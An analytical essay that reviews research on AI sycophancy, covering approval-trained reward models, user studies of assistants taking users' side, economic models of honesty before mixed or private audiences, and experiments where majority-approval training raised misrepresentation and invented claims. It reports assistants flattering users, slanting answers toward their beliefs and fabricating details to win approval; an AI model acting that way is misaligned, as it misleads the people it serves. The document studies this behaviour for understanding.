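Whether people prefer agreement or correction, even clearly, doesn't by itself determine whether an assistant becomes more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact condition under which sycophancy increases in the idealized training described earlier, where $\beta$ is the strength of optimization and $r$ is an answer's score.

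Take one question that contains a false belief, and sort all the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let $a$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let $m_A$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_C$ its average over the corrections, with each answer weighted by how likely the starting model is to give it. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

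$$\frac{a(1-a)\,(m_A - m_C)}{a\,m_A + (1-a)\,m_C}.$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_A$ is greater than $m_C$. If optimization is weak, this nearly always means that agreeing answers have the higher average score. If it is strong, the exponential gives the few highest-scoring answers much more weight than the rest.

Suppose every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0, but one in ten is charming and scores 3. The average agreeing answer scores only 0.3, so the ratings favor correction on average. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, training with $\beta = 0.5$ lowers this to 17%, but $\beta = 1$ raises it to 21% and $\beta = 2$ raises it to 58%. The raters' preferences are the same in all three cases, but a higher $\beta$ means stronger optimization, which makes the charming answers more common.

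The scores come from people's comparisons, and here too a simple count of wins can mislead. Let $P$ be the chance that raters prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correction. If people's choices fit the usual reward-model formula, the agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when the average of

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

over all such pairs is positive. A pair in which agreement wins 60% of the time contributes about 0.4. A pair in which it wins 1% of the time contributes about −4.6, enough to cancel eleven of the others. So agreement can win most comparisons while the average score still favors correction, if people occasionally find an agreeing answer terrible. For the same reason, the gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured don't by themselves reveal what an assistant trained on those datasets would do, and the team did not train one on them.

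Shapira and colleagues also measured how publicly available reward models score agreement. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The answers that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated more answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

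On most of these questions, then, truthful answers scored higher. This may be why optimization had mixed effects in the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But during its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat mistakes and to slant its feedback toward the user's opinion of a text. Some sycophancy existed before that stage, so ratings can't be its only source.

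### How users rate an assistant that takes their side

Advice about a quarrel with a friend is harder to check than an answer to a factual question, because the assistant hears only one side and the person asking is often the only witness. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such conflicts with 2,405 participants.

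In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dispute from a Reddit forum, whose members had voted that this person was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

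An earlier version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted under the same title in 2025, gives the ratings for the live chat and one of the imagined disputes. In both, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using the assistant again for similar questions 13% higher. Their trust in its competence was 6% higher in the imagined dispute and 8% higher in the live chat, and their trust in its moral character was 6% and 9% higher, respectively.

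This is good evidence that people like an assistant to take their side, but it probably overstates how much approval an assistant would lose by being honest. The rival assistant in the live chat was instructed to find the user's conduct "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever had happened. Many of the conflicts were ambiguous, and an honest adviser would have found something to say for both parties. Even so, the reported difference of 0.46 points implies that the hostile version scored about 5 out of 7 for quality. People seem to mind being told they are wrong much less than premise 1 might suggest.

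In the speed-camera example, pandering scores higher in private chats whenever the accurate answer gets even slightly less approval than agreement does. Training that optimizes hard for that score can then turn a modest preference among users into a strong habit in the model.

The experiments also offer a little evidence on whether it matters whose problem is being discussed. If people liked agreement much more when the problem was their own, the difference in quality ratings should have been larger in the live chats than in the imagined disputes, but it was 9% in both. However, the texts and procedures differed, and participants in the imagined disputes were trying to answer as if the problem were theirs.

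When participants described the assistants in their own words, they called the sycophantic one objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the other. Many of them apparently liked the agreement because they took it for an independent opinion, not because they wanted flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift away from sycophantic assistants once people can see the sycophancy. The public mockery of GPT-4o in April 2025 fits this suggestion.

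People who mistake agreement for an independent opinion may also act on it. After one live chat, participants who talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than those who talked to the other version. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Whether participants were told the reply came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to either measure.

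### Approval now and approval later

Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings immediately after the reply or chat, before anybody had spoken to the friend. The results could be different for later approval, which people give once they have seen the consequences, or for reflective approval, which they would give if they knew how the assistant had arrived at its answer. At the end of the live-chat experiment, the researchers told participants that the assistant's stance had been fixed in advance. Asking for ratings again after this would have measured reflective approval almost directly, but the researchers collected ratings only beforehand.

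*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), another study led by Anthropic researchers, provides some evidence on later approval from Claude's users. It searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that could "disempower" the user by leading them to false beliefs about reality, making moral judgments on their behalf, or taking over personal decisions, for instance by writing every message to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations by Anthropic's estimate, depending on the subject.

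The team also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations in general. This held for all three kinds and across subjects such as health and relationships.

The result was different when the conversation showed signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent a message the assistant wrote and then come back to say things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-ups in such conversations was substantially below average, as it was when users had adopted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs. But when users had adopted a false belief and showed signs of acting on it, the share was still above average. In the cases the team describes, people had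 come to believe in conspiracies, ended relationships or confronted supposed enemies, and most still believed what the assistant had confirmed.

These ratings are hard to interpret. The classifier used expressions of regret as one of its signs, so it is not very surprising that regretful users gave fewer thumbs-ups. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker one. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Drafting a message for someone is not the same as agreeing with them, so only part of the result is about sycophancy.

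Raw thumbs-ups and a developer's reward model can also favor different answers. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts meant to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing by this reward model did not change the share of such replies much, so it neither favored them, as users apparently did, nor did much to filter them out.

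None of these studies followed the same people for weeks and asked them again. Still, the split between regretted messages and lasting false beliefs suggests that later ratings would expose only some errors. A user who sends a bad message to a former partner gets an angry reply and can blame the assistant for it. The cook with the wrong oven temperature also learns of the mistake from the result. But if Ana believes that speed cameras caused the entire fall in crashes, nothing in her daily life will contradict her, and she will probably be as pleased with the answer in a year as she was on the first day.

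## Why a mixed audience can keep a speaker honest

Experience may never correct Ana, but an audience that included Ben might have kept the speaker from misleading her. Economists have modeled this in two main ways. In some models, the listeners want the truth and the speaker may want to hide it. In others, the readers enjoy hearing that they were right. Both kinds of model give some support to premises 2 and 3, but only under conditions that a private assistant doesn't always meet.

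### One speaker and two listeners

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two states of the world is true and two listeners who don't. "Cheap talk" means claims that carry no penalty in themselves and that nobody can verify. After hearing the speaker, each listener chooses between two actions, one of which suits her in state 1 and the other in state 2. Both listeners therefore want the truth, but the speaker may not want them to have it, because their actions affect the speaker too.

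Let $v_1$ be what the speaker gains in state 1 if the first listener believes the truth instead of the falsehood, and let $v_2$ be the same gain in state 2. For the second listener, call the gains $w_1$ and $w_2$. A negative number means that the speaker does better by fooling her. In private, the speaker can be honest with the first listener only if

$$v_1 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v_2 \ge 0,$$

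and with the second only if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both nonnegative. In public, a lie reaches both of them, so the conditions become

$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0.$$

Both conditions must hold because the listeners know the speaker's payoffs. If the speaker would claim "state 1" whether or not it is true, the claim carries no information, and a sensible listener ignores it even when it is true.

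Proposition 1 of the paper follows from the addition. If the speaker has reason to be honest with each listener in private, every part of the sums is nonnegative, so the sums are too, and the speaker has reason to be honest in public. But a speaker can have reason to be honest in public without having reason to be honest with every listener in private, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative.

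One of the paper's examples is a firm that deals with a bond-rating agency and a labor union. The firm would like the agency to think profits are high and the union to think they are low. Suppose $v = (3, -1)$ for the agency and $w = (-1, 3)$ for the union:

| Gain from telling the truth | Agency alone | Union alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits are high | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Profits are low | −1 | 3 | 2 |

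If the firm spoke to each listener privately, it would tell the agency that profits are high and the union that they are low, whatever the truth, so neither could believe it. When it speaks to both publicly, it would lose more with one listener by lying than it would gain with the other, so it tells the truth whether profits are high or low. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and it is the best case for premise 3.

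A second listener can also make an honest speaker lie. Suppose a firm talks to investors, with $v = (1, 1)$, and to a rival considering entering its market, with $w = (-3, 1)$. The firm has no reason to lie to investors in private. But if the market is profitable (state 1), telling the rival so invites competition and lowers the firm's payoff by 3. In public, the payoffs from honesty sum to −2 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the firm would say the market is unprofitable whichever state is true, and the investors lose information they could have had in private. The paper calls this subversion and gives letters of recommendation as another example, because a referee may be less frank if the candidate will read the letter.

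In the remaining cases, the speaker can be honest in private with both listeners, with only one, or with neither. If only one, that listener's presence also keeps the speaker honest with the other. If neither, the speaker can't be honest in front of both together either. A mixed audience therefore has no general tendency to make speakers honest. The result depends on how large the temptations to lie are and whether they point in opposite directions.

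### Truth has to be worth something to the speaker

Mutual discipline worked for the firm because the value of a high rating depended on the firm's actual profits. The firm always wanted a high rating, but it was worth 3 when profits were high and only 1 when they were low.

Approval may not work like this. Suppose Ana gives a thumbs-up to any praise of speed cameras and Ben gives one to any criticism, and neither ever finds out who was right. Each thumbs-up is then worth the same to the speaker in both states, so $v_2 = -v_1$ and $w_2 = -w_1$. The two public sums are equal and opposite, so one is negative unless both are zero. With $v = (3, -3)$ and $w = (-2, 2)$, for example, the sums are 1 and −1, and the speaker takes Ana's side whatever the figures show. If Ana's and Ben's approval were worth the same, the speaker would be indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

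This follows directly from the honesty conditions, although Farrell and Gibbons don't discuss it. Premise 3 therefore requires both two camps that cancel each other out and some approval for the truth itself, as there was for the accurate answer on the town's website.

A speaker who can be honest in public may still prefer to say nothing useful. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay. Suppose each employee gains 3 by staying if she is promoted, 1 by leaving if she isn't, and nothing otherwise. With an even chance of promotion, staying is worth 1.5 on average and leaving 0.5, so both stay as long as neither knows. An honest announcement would make one of them leave, so the boss keeps quiet. Silence, like vagueness, is a way around premise 2.

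### Listeners who lean in opposite directions

*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends the analysis to truths that come in degrees. The truth $\theta$ can be any number from 0 to 1, and the speaker wants both listeners to choose exactly $\theta$. Listener $i$ would rather choose $\theta + b_i$, where $b_i$ is her bias. For example, suppose a planner knows how many new homes a town needs, measured on this scale. A builder would like to exceed that number by half the scale ($b = 1/2$), and a conservation group would like to fall short of it by the same amount ($b = -1/2$).

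In private, the planner is tempted to understate the need to the builder, who would otherwise build too much. The builder expects this and adjusts upward, which tempts the planner to understate the need further. With a bias this large, the builder can learn nothing from what the planner says. The conservation group learns nothing either, because the planner is tempted to exaggerate the need when talking to it.

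In public, suppose both listeners expect an honest figure and the planner shifts it by $\Delta$. The builder then misses the planner's target by $\Delta + 1/2$ and the conservation group by $\Delta - 1/2$. If the planner's loss is the sum of the squared misses, it is

$$\left(\Delta + \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(\Delta - \tfrac12\right)^2 = 2\Delta^2 + \tfrac12,$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. The planner can't improve on the exact truth, and both listeners can believe it.

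If an unbiased listener replaces the conservation group, the loss becomes $\Delta^2 + (\Delta + 1/2)^2$, which is smallest at $\Delta = -1/4$, so the planner has an incentive to understate the figure in public. When every value of $\theta$ is equally likely, this incentive is just large enough that neither listener learns anything from public talk. In private, the unbiased listener would learn the exact number.

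In general, if the speaker cares equally about the two listeners, a public message works like a message to a single listener with the average of their biases. Public talk is therefore better for the speaker when the listeners' biases are far apart but moderate on average, as in a town that splits evenly over speed cameras. Private talk is at least as good when their biases are extreme on average, which is closer to the case of a town where nearly everybody sides with Ana.

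Goltsman and Pavlov point out that the same mathematics describes a speaker with one listener, whose bias is equally likely to be either of two values. Likewise, in the earlier speed-camera calculation, an assistant unsure of a user's side was in the same position as one addressing a crowd.

Combining public and private talk can also work better than using either alone. When the two listeners have biases of 0 and 1/4, the speaker's average loss is about 0.146 if all talk is private and 0.135 if all of it is public. It falls to 0.129 if the speaker first announces publicly whether $\theta$ is above or below 0.73 and then, if it is above, tells the unbiased listener the exact figure in private. The public announcement prevents the speaker from telling one listener "high" and the other "low", and the private message adds detail that only one of them can use. This gives some reason to think that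 an assistant could tailor the details of an answer without becoming less honest if it had to make the same main claim to everyone.

### What people did in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students, who earned money for the points they won. In each round, one student saw the result of a coin toss and sent the message "heads" or "tails", and was free to lie. The students first played in pairs and later in groups of three, where both listeners got the same message. Everyone could see the payoffs.

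In the mutual discipline game, the speaker always earned more if the first listener acted as though the coin had landed tails, by 20 points if it had and 10 if it hadn't. The same was true of the second listener, with heads and tails swapped. Speakers told the truth 43% of the time with only the first listener, 62.5% with only the second, and 94% when both were listening.

Subversion was weaker than the theory predicts. Speakers who had no conflict with their only listener were truthful 97% of the time. Adding a listener they wanted to mislead lowered this to 80%, not the predicted 50%, where a message about a coin toss is worthless. The first listener's trust fell much further, from 97% to 22%, even though she would have earned more by continuing to believe the speaker.

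Listeners also had trouble seeing how another listener affected the speaker. In one game, the speaker wanted to mislead the second listener but had a stronger reason to be honest with the first. Speakers told the truth 92% of the time, yet second listeners acted on the message only 17% of the time, apparently because they considered only their own conflict with the speaker. These mistakes became less common as the students gained experience.

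The most worrying result for the argument about assistants may come from the private messages in the mutual discipline game. Listeners acted on these messages 81% and 85% of the time, although the messages were true only 43% and 62.5% of the time. These students believed private lies even with the speaker's incentives on the screen in front of them, whereas in theory such lies are harmless in one respect because nobody believes them.

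People may also be more honest than a system that developers optimize for approval. In Li and Peeters's *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, participants playing an established firm had a reason to understate market demand to two possible competitors, but their messages were still informative. However, the competitors' decisions were no more efficient than they could have been without any messages. Some of the students in both experiments probably disliked lying. An assistant has no such reluctance unless it acquires it in training, so it could follow its incentives more closely than the students followed theirs.

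### Readers who like to hear that they are right

In these models, each listener wants to know the true state. Ana and Ben are more like the readers in *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005), who dislike slant but also like news that fits what they already believe.

The paper illustrates slant with two newspapers' stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%, neither of which contains a false statement. One is headlined "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and leaves out the earlier figure. The other is headlined "Turnaround in Sight", reports a rise of just 0.2 points, quotes an optimist and leaves out the level.

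In the model, a newspaper has data $d$ and reports $n = d + s$, where $s$ is the slant. A reader with belief $b$ gets the utility

$$U = \bar{u} - \chi s^2 - \phi\,(n - b)^2 - P.$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the basic value of reading the news and $P$ is the price. The number $\chi$ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and $\phi$ measures how much the reader dislikes news that conflicts with the belief. To please one reader as much as possible, the newspaper sets the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero, which gives

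$$s = \lambda\,(b - d), \qquad n = \lambda b + (1-\lambda)\,d, \qquad\text{where } \lambda = \frac{\phi}{\phi + \chi}.$$

The best report is a mixture of what the reader believes and what the data show. If $\phi = \chi$, it lies halfway between them. If the reader cares only about accuracy, $\phi$ is zero and so is the slant. If the reader doesn't mind slant at all, $\chi$ is zero and the report matches the reader's belief.

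When all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant toward it as much as a single newspaper would, though they charge less. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign affairs as a likely case, because readers in one country may hold similar views of another.

### Slant in one message and in many

We can also use the utility function to compare a speaker who sends everyone the same message with one who sends each reader a different message. The comparison below is derived from Mullainathan and Shleifer's model but does not appear in their paper.

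Suppose the speaker wants the highest average approval, measured by $U$, and charges everybody the same price. Let $\bar{b}$ be the readers' average belief and $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ the variance of their beliefs, a measure of audience heterogeneity. With one message for all, the speaker does best by slanting toward the average belief, so the squared slant is

$$\lambda^2(\bar{b} - d)^2.$$

With one message per reader, each reader's message has slant $\lambda(b - d)$. The average of $(b-d)^2$ over the readers equals $(\bar b - d)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$, so the mean squared slant is

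$$\lambda^2\left[(\bar{b} - d)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)\right].$$

Tailoring adds $\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)$. The addition is never negative, and it is zero only if the readers all agree or if nobody cares about confirmation.

Let $\phi = \chi = 1$, so that $\lambda = 1/2$. Suppose residents' beliefs about speed cameras are spread evenly from −1 for the strongest opponents to 1 for the strongest supporters, and the evidence is mildly favorable, at $d = 0.4$. The average belief is 0 and the variance is 1/3. A speaker who sends everybody the same message reports 0.2, which gives a squared slant of 0.04. In private, the speaker reports 0.7 to the strongest supporter and −0.3 to the strongest opponent. The mean squared slant across residents is 0.123, about three times as high.

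Now shift everybody's belief up by 1, so that beliefs run from 0 to 2 and the town as a whole is too enthusiastic about cameras:

| Mean squared slant | Beliefs from −1 to 1 | Beliefs from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One message for all | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| One message for each half of the town | 0.103 | 0.153 |
| One message per reader | 0.123 | 0.173 |

Tailoring adds 0.083 in both columns. But the single message is worse than before, because the speaker now has to please a crowd that errs in one direction, and the tailored messages contain this shared error too. A mixed audience removes only the slant that comes from disagreement. A large enough shared error can matter more than what tailoring adds.

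In the middle row, the assistant can tell only whether a resident is in the more enthusiastic or the less enthusiastic half of the town, but it already produces three quarters of the extra slant. More generally, the extra slant is $\lambda^2$ times the variance in beliefs that the assistant can predict from its information about users.

Some residents get a more accurate answer in private than from the shared message. In the first column, they are the 40% of the town with beliefs between 0 and 0.8. They were nearly right to begin with, and the speaker had slanted the shared message away from them to please the opponents. In the second column, they are half the town. Squaring also gives heavy weight to the largest slants. Without squaring, the average size of the slant rises from 0.2 to 0.29 in the first column and from 0.3 to only 0.34 in the second.

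The result depends strongly on how much readers care about accuracy. If they dislike slant nine times as much as they dislike contradiction, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and tailoring adds only 0.003 to the mean squared slant. The experiments on people's own quarrels suggested that users may mind contradiction less than premise 1 implies. If so, private and public answers could differ quite little.

Tailoring also raises average approval, by 0.167 in both columns. Part of this gain may be a real benefit, because people can take in more from news that interests them. In the model in *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation* (2019), every voter pays less attention to a broadcast designed for a representative voter than to news designed for them individually.

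### Competing newspapers and the reader who compares them

When readers disagree, two competing newspapers slant far more than a single one does. In the model, each aims at a point 1.5 times as far from the center as the most extreme reader on its side. In the town with beliefs from −1 to 1, the newspapers aim at −1.5 and 1.5. When the evidence is at 0.4, they report −0.55 and 0.95, and the mean squared slant is 0.60, fifteen times that of the single message.

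The newspapers go to these extremes because they compete on price. If they were similar, either could attract the other's readers with a small discount, so they move apart until both can charge more. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that a single owner of both newspapers would cater to readers' tastes but not go beyond the most extreme readers. A company that runs one assistant is more like this owner, so 0.123 is a better guide than 0.60 to the effect of private answers. Competing assistants that tried to distinguish themselves by their politics could be worse.

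Despite the 0.60, the paper concludes that readers' diversity matters more for accuracy than competition does. The benefit goes to what it calls a conscientious reader, who reads both newspapers. In the model, newspapers slant by leaving out facts. One omits some of the unfavorable facts and the other some of the favorable ones, so she can recover the full set by reading both. But when all readers share a belief, both newspapers slant in the same direction, and reading both tells her no more than reading the less slanted one.

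Diversity therefore helps in two ways. When everyone gets the same message, disagreement within the audience limits the slant in that message. When messages differ, disagreement doesn't limit the slant in any one of them and may increase it, but it leaves a record from which a careful person can recover the truth.

Ana's and Ben's private answers fit the second case well, since each contains the fact that the other leaves out. But Ana can't get Ben's answer as easily as she could buy a second newspaper. She may not know that it exists, and the assistant has no editorial reputation from which she could tell which way her own answer leans. Asking again may not help, because the assistant still has her profile. Averaging everyone's private answers would help less than comparing the facts in them, because in the model the tailored reports average 0.2, the same as the slanted public message.

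### Listeners who don't know what the speaker wants

Farrell and Gibbons assume that listeners understand the speaker's motives and discount what they hear. In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) model a committee vote on a project in which members discount private messages almost entirely. The head of the committee orders a test of the project, sees the result alone and can then talk to the members together or one at a time. Once she has decided to propose the project, she wants as many votes as possible, so in private she would tell each member whatever is most likely to win a yes. The members know this, so they learn nothing from her private messages except that she is proposing the project.

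Private talk therefore never gets her a better result than public talk. She can do better in public if two members of the audience are what the paper calls "conflicting allies", who each share some interests with her but not with each other. By siding openly with one of them, she can earn that member's trust. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which a speaker could commit to a reporting rule in advance and did better in private.

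If users were as suspicious as these committee members, a flattering assistant would gain nothing from answering privately, and companies would have a reason to make its answers public or commit to a rule. But Ben doesn't know how training rewarded the assistant or which facts in his profile shaped the answer. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people called the sycophantic assistant fair or objective about as often as the other one. Tailored answers can therefore succeed where, according to the theory, they should fail, and users may come away with a false belief as well as less information.

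Even a listener who reasons well can go wrong if she doesn't realize that someone has selected the evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that sycophancy biases which data people see, and that even true examples chosen this way can leave them strongly committed to a belief for which they have little evidence. In its experiment, people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Random examples of the rule sometimes conflicted with their guesses, but a sycophantic assistant supplied valid examples that fitted them. Ordinary models behaved much like one explicitly told to confirm the user's idea.

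Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, cite a reassuring study by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann, in which AI advice made people's choices less polarized on average even though it was measurably sycophantic. Both can be true. In the newspaper model with $\lambda = 1/2$, every tailored report is slanted toward the reader's belief but is still closer to the evidence than that belief is. The fiercest opponent of cameras, at −1, reads a report of −0.3. If she takes it at face value, she ends up less wrong than before, but less well informed than an honest answer would have left her.

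### Reputation and the answers that people check

Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, which might keep a speaker honest in private. If the assistant benefits when Ben comes back, misleading him today may work against it. But this gives the assistant a reason to look reliable, which is different from a reason to be truthful.

An older argument by Gentzkow and Shapiro, summarized by Cheng and Reshidi, shows how a source can improve its reputation by agreeing with users. Suppose a user correctly believes that the answer to a type of question is "yes" 80% of the time. A perfect source says "no" 20% of the time. A source that is right only 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, says "no" 38% of the time. A "no" is therefore evidence of a poor source, so a source that depends on its reputation has a reason to say "yes" even when its own evidence points to "no".

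Cheng and Reshidi find that the incentive can reverse when answers come in degrees. In their model, a company advertises how precise its assistant is, but the assistant may be less precise on the user's topic. Suppose the user expects a value of 0 and the assistant's evidence points to 10. An assistant as good as advertised might put 80% of the weight on its evidence and answer 8, while a weaker one should put only 50% on it and answer 5. Answers far from what the user expects therefore look like a sign of quality, so the weaker assistant has a reason to exaggerate and say more than 5. Checking every answer with the same probability reduces the exaggeration but never removes it, even if the user checks them all.

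But people are more likely to check an answer that surprises them. If this difference is large enough, the weaker assistant does best by moving some answers toward what the user already believes, where its errors are less likely to be caught. This produces sycophancy even though nobody rewards agreement itself. No pattern of checking in the model makes complete truthfulness the best policy.

Cheng and Reshidi model one user at a time, but their result suggests another reason a mixed audience could matter. Ana is unlikely to check a private claim that the cameras caused the whole drop in crashes, because she expected it. If the town publishes the same claim, it surprises Ben, who then has good reason to look up the figures for the other roads. On a divisive question, nearly any slanted public statement will surprise somebody. With a profile of a particular user, however, the assistant can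 identify claims that user won't think to check. The protection also depends on readers disagreeing. If the whole town believes that the cameras caused the drop, nobody is surprised, and a public error can be as unlikely to be checked as a private one.

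## When a mixed audience rewards falsehood or vagueness

A mixed audience does little to protect truthfulness when its members share a mistake, cannot check a claim, or can each read a vague message as agreeing with them.

### Mistakes that the audience shares

Extensive research has found no benefit from teaching students in their preferred "learning style", such as visual or auditory. Yet *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers believed that this helps students learn better. Popular misconceptions of this kind about the brain and learning are called "neuromyths". In most surveys, from many countries, teachers accept 40 to 60% of them.

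Suppose British teachers voted on an answer about learning styles. By the same calculation as in the speed-camera town, the false answer would get 93% approval, so the accurate answer would win only if more than 93% of the teachers approved of it. In private chats, all of them would have to approve. Shared-message approval and individual approval therefore lead to different behavior only when between 93% and 100% of the teachers would approve of the accurate answer, and recruiting voters from more countries would hardly widen that narrow range.

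More knowledgeable voters might not help either. In the same survey, teachers who recognized more true statements about the brain also believed more of the myths. Several later studies of working teachers found the same pattern, though studies of trainee teachers tend to find the opposite.

Language models can pick up popular errors without being trained on approval. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models had learned mainly by imitating text from the web, including its errors. Lin and colleagues suggested training on a different objective, and human approval is one candidate. It would probably have helped if the judges got 94% of the questions right,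 but it could do harm if they believed half of the neuromyths.

By 2025, models did better than teachers on these myths, at least when asked directly. Richter and colleagues gave 20 neuromyths to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, 14 times each. When asked whether a statement was correct, the models erred 26 to 27% of the time. When the myth was built into a request that a teacher might make, such as one for resources for "my visual learners", they failed to point out the misconception 51 to 66% of the time. Asking for an answer based on scientific evidence helped only a little, but asking the models to correct unsupported assumptions lowered the error rate to between 14 and 24%.

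The models often classified a myth correctly and then helped a teacher act on it. Richter and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, though a model may simply be doing the task it was given.

Newer models that reason before answering still have this weakness. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly its questions presupposed a false claim, from level 0 to level 4. The accuracy of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 79% at level 0 to 30% at level 4 with medium reasoning, and from 73% to 16% without reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B fell from 80% to 55% with reasoning. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

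### Claims that nobody in the audience can check

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the approval of a majority. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

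The audience was 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o mini. For each source text, the model in training wrote two messages and every persona chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each persona thought of the two messages.

Finally, the personas compared messages from the trained and original models. With text feedback, Qwen won 7.5 percentage points more than half of the comparisons on social media, 3.0 in elections and 0.5 in sales. Llama's margins were 2.4, 4.9 and 5.9 points. GPT-4o graded the messages for five problems, and the table gives the percentage of messages with each one:

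| | Qwen, original | Qwen, majority choice | Qwen, plus text feedback | Llama, original | Llama, majority choice | Llama, plus text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
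| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou correctly report this as a 188.6% increase, but it amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Most of the other increases were smaller than two percentage points.

Llama's disinformation rate on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also became more popular. Training for the same audience thus changed the two models' rates in opposite directions. Llama started at almost five times Qwen's rate and both ended near 5%, so training may have moved both toward a style that these personas liked, regardless of the effect on accuracy.

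Falsehood and success were also less closely linked than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain is for Llama without text feedback, while the rise in deception is for Llama with it. Without text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its sales hardly changed, so it is difficult to call those falsehoods a trade-off for higher sales.

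The grading was fairly crude. "Disinformation" meant any number missing from the source, so the grading missed false claims without numbers and flagged true figures from elsewhere. One flagged post said that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. "Populism" meant phrases like "take back", which need not be false. El and Zou labeled 20 examples per problem by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for each of four problems and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

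In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training on majority choices, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and with text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentions. The personas judging the pitches saw only the two pitches, not the description, so none of them could catch the invention. The personas, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, differed far more in personality than in what they knew, and a single model supplied all their judgments.

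El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism still increased, by an average of 18% and 19% relative to the original models, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. They also asked 38 people to choose between sales pitches from the original Llama and the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to real people. It doesn't show that people reward falsehood, because GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches.

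No model in the experiment learned to write a separate message for each persona. The results therefore show that majority approval can make a model less truthful than it was, but not whether individual approval would have made it even less truthful.

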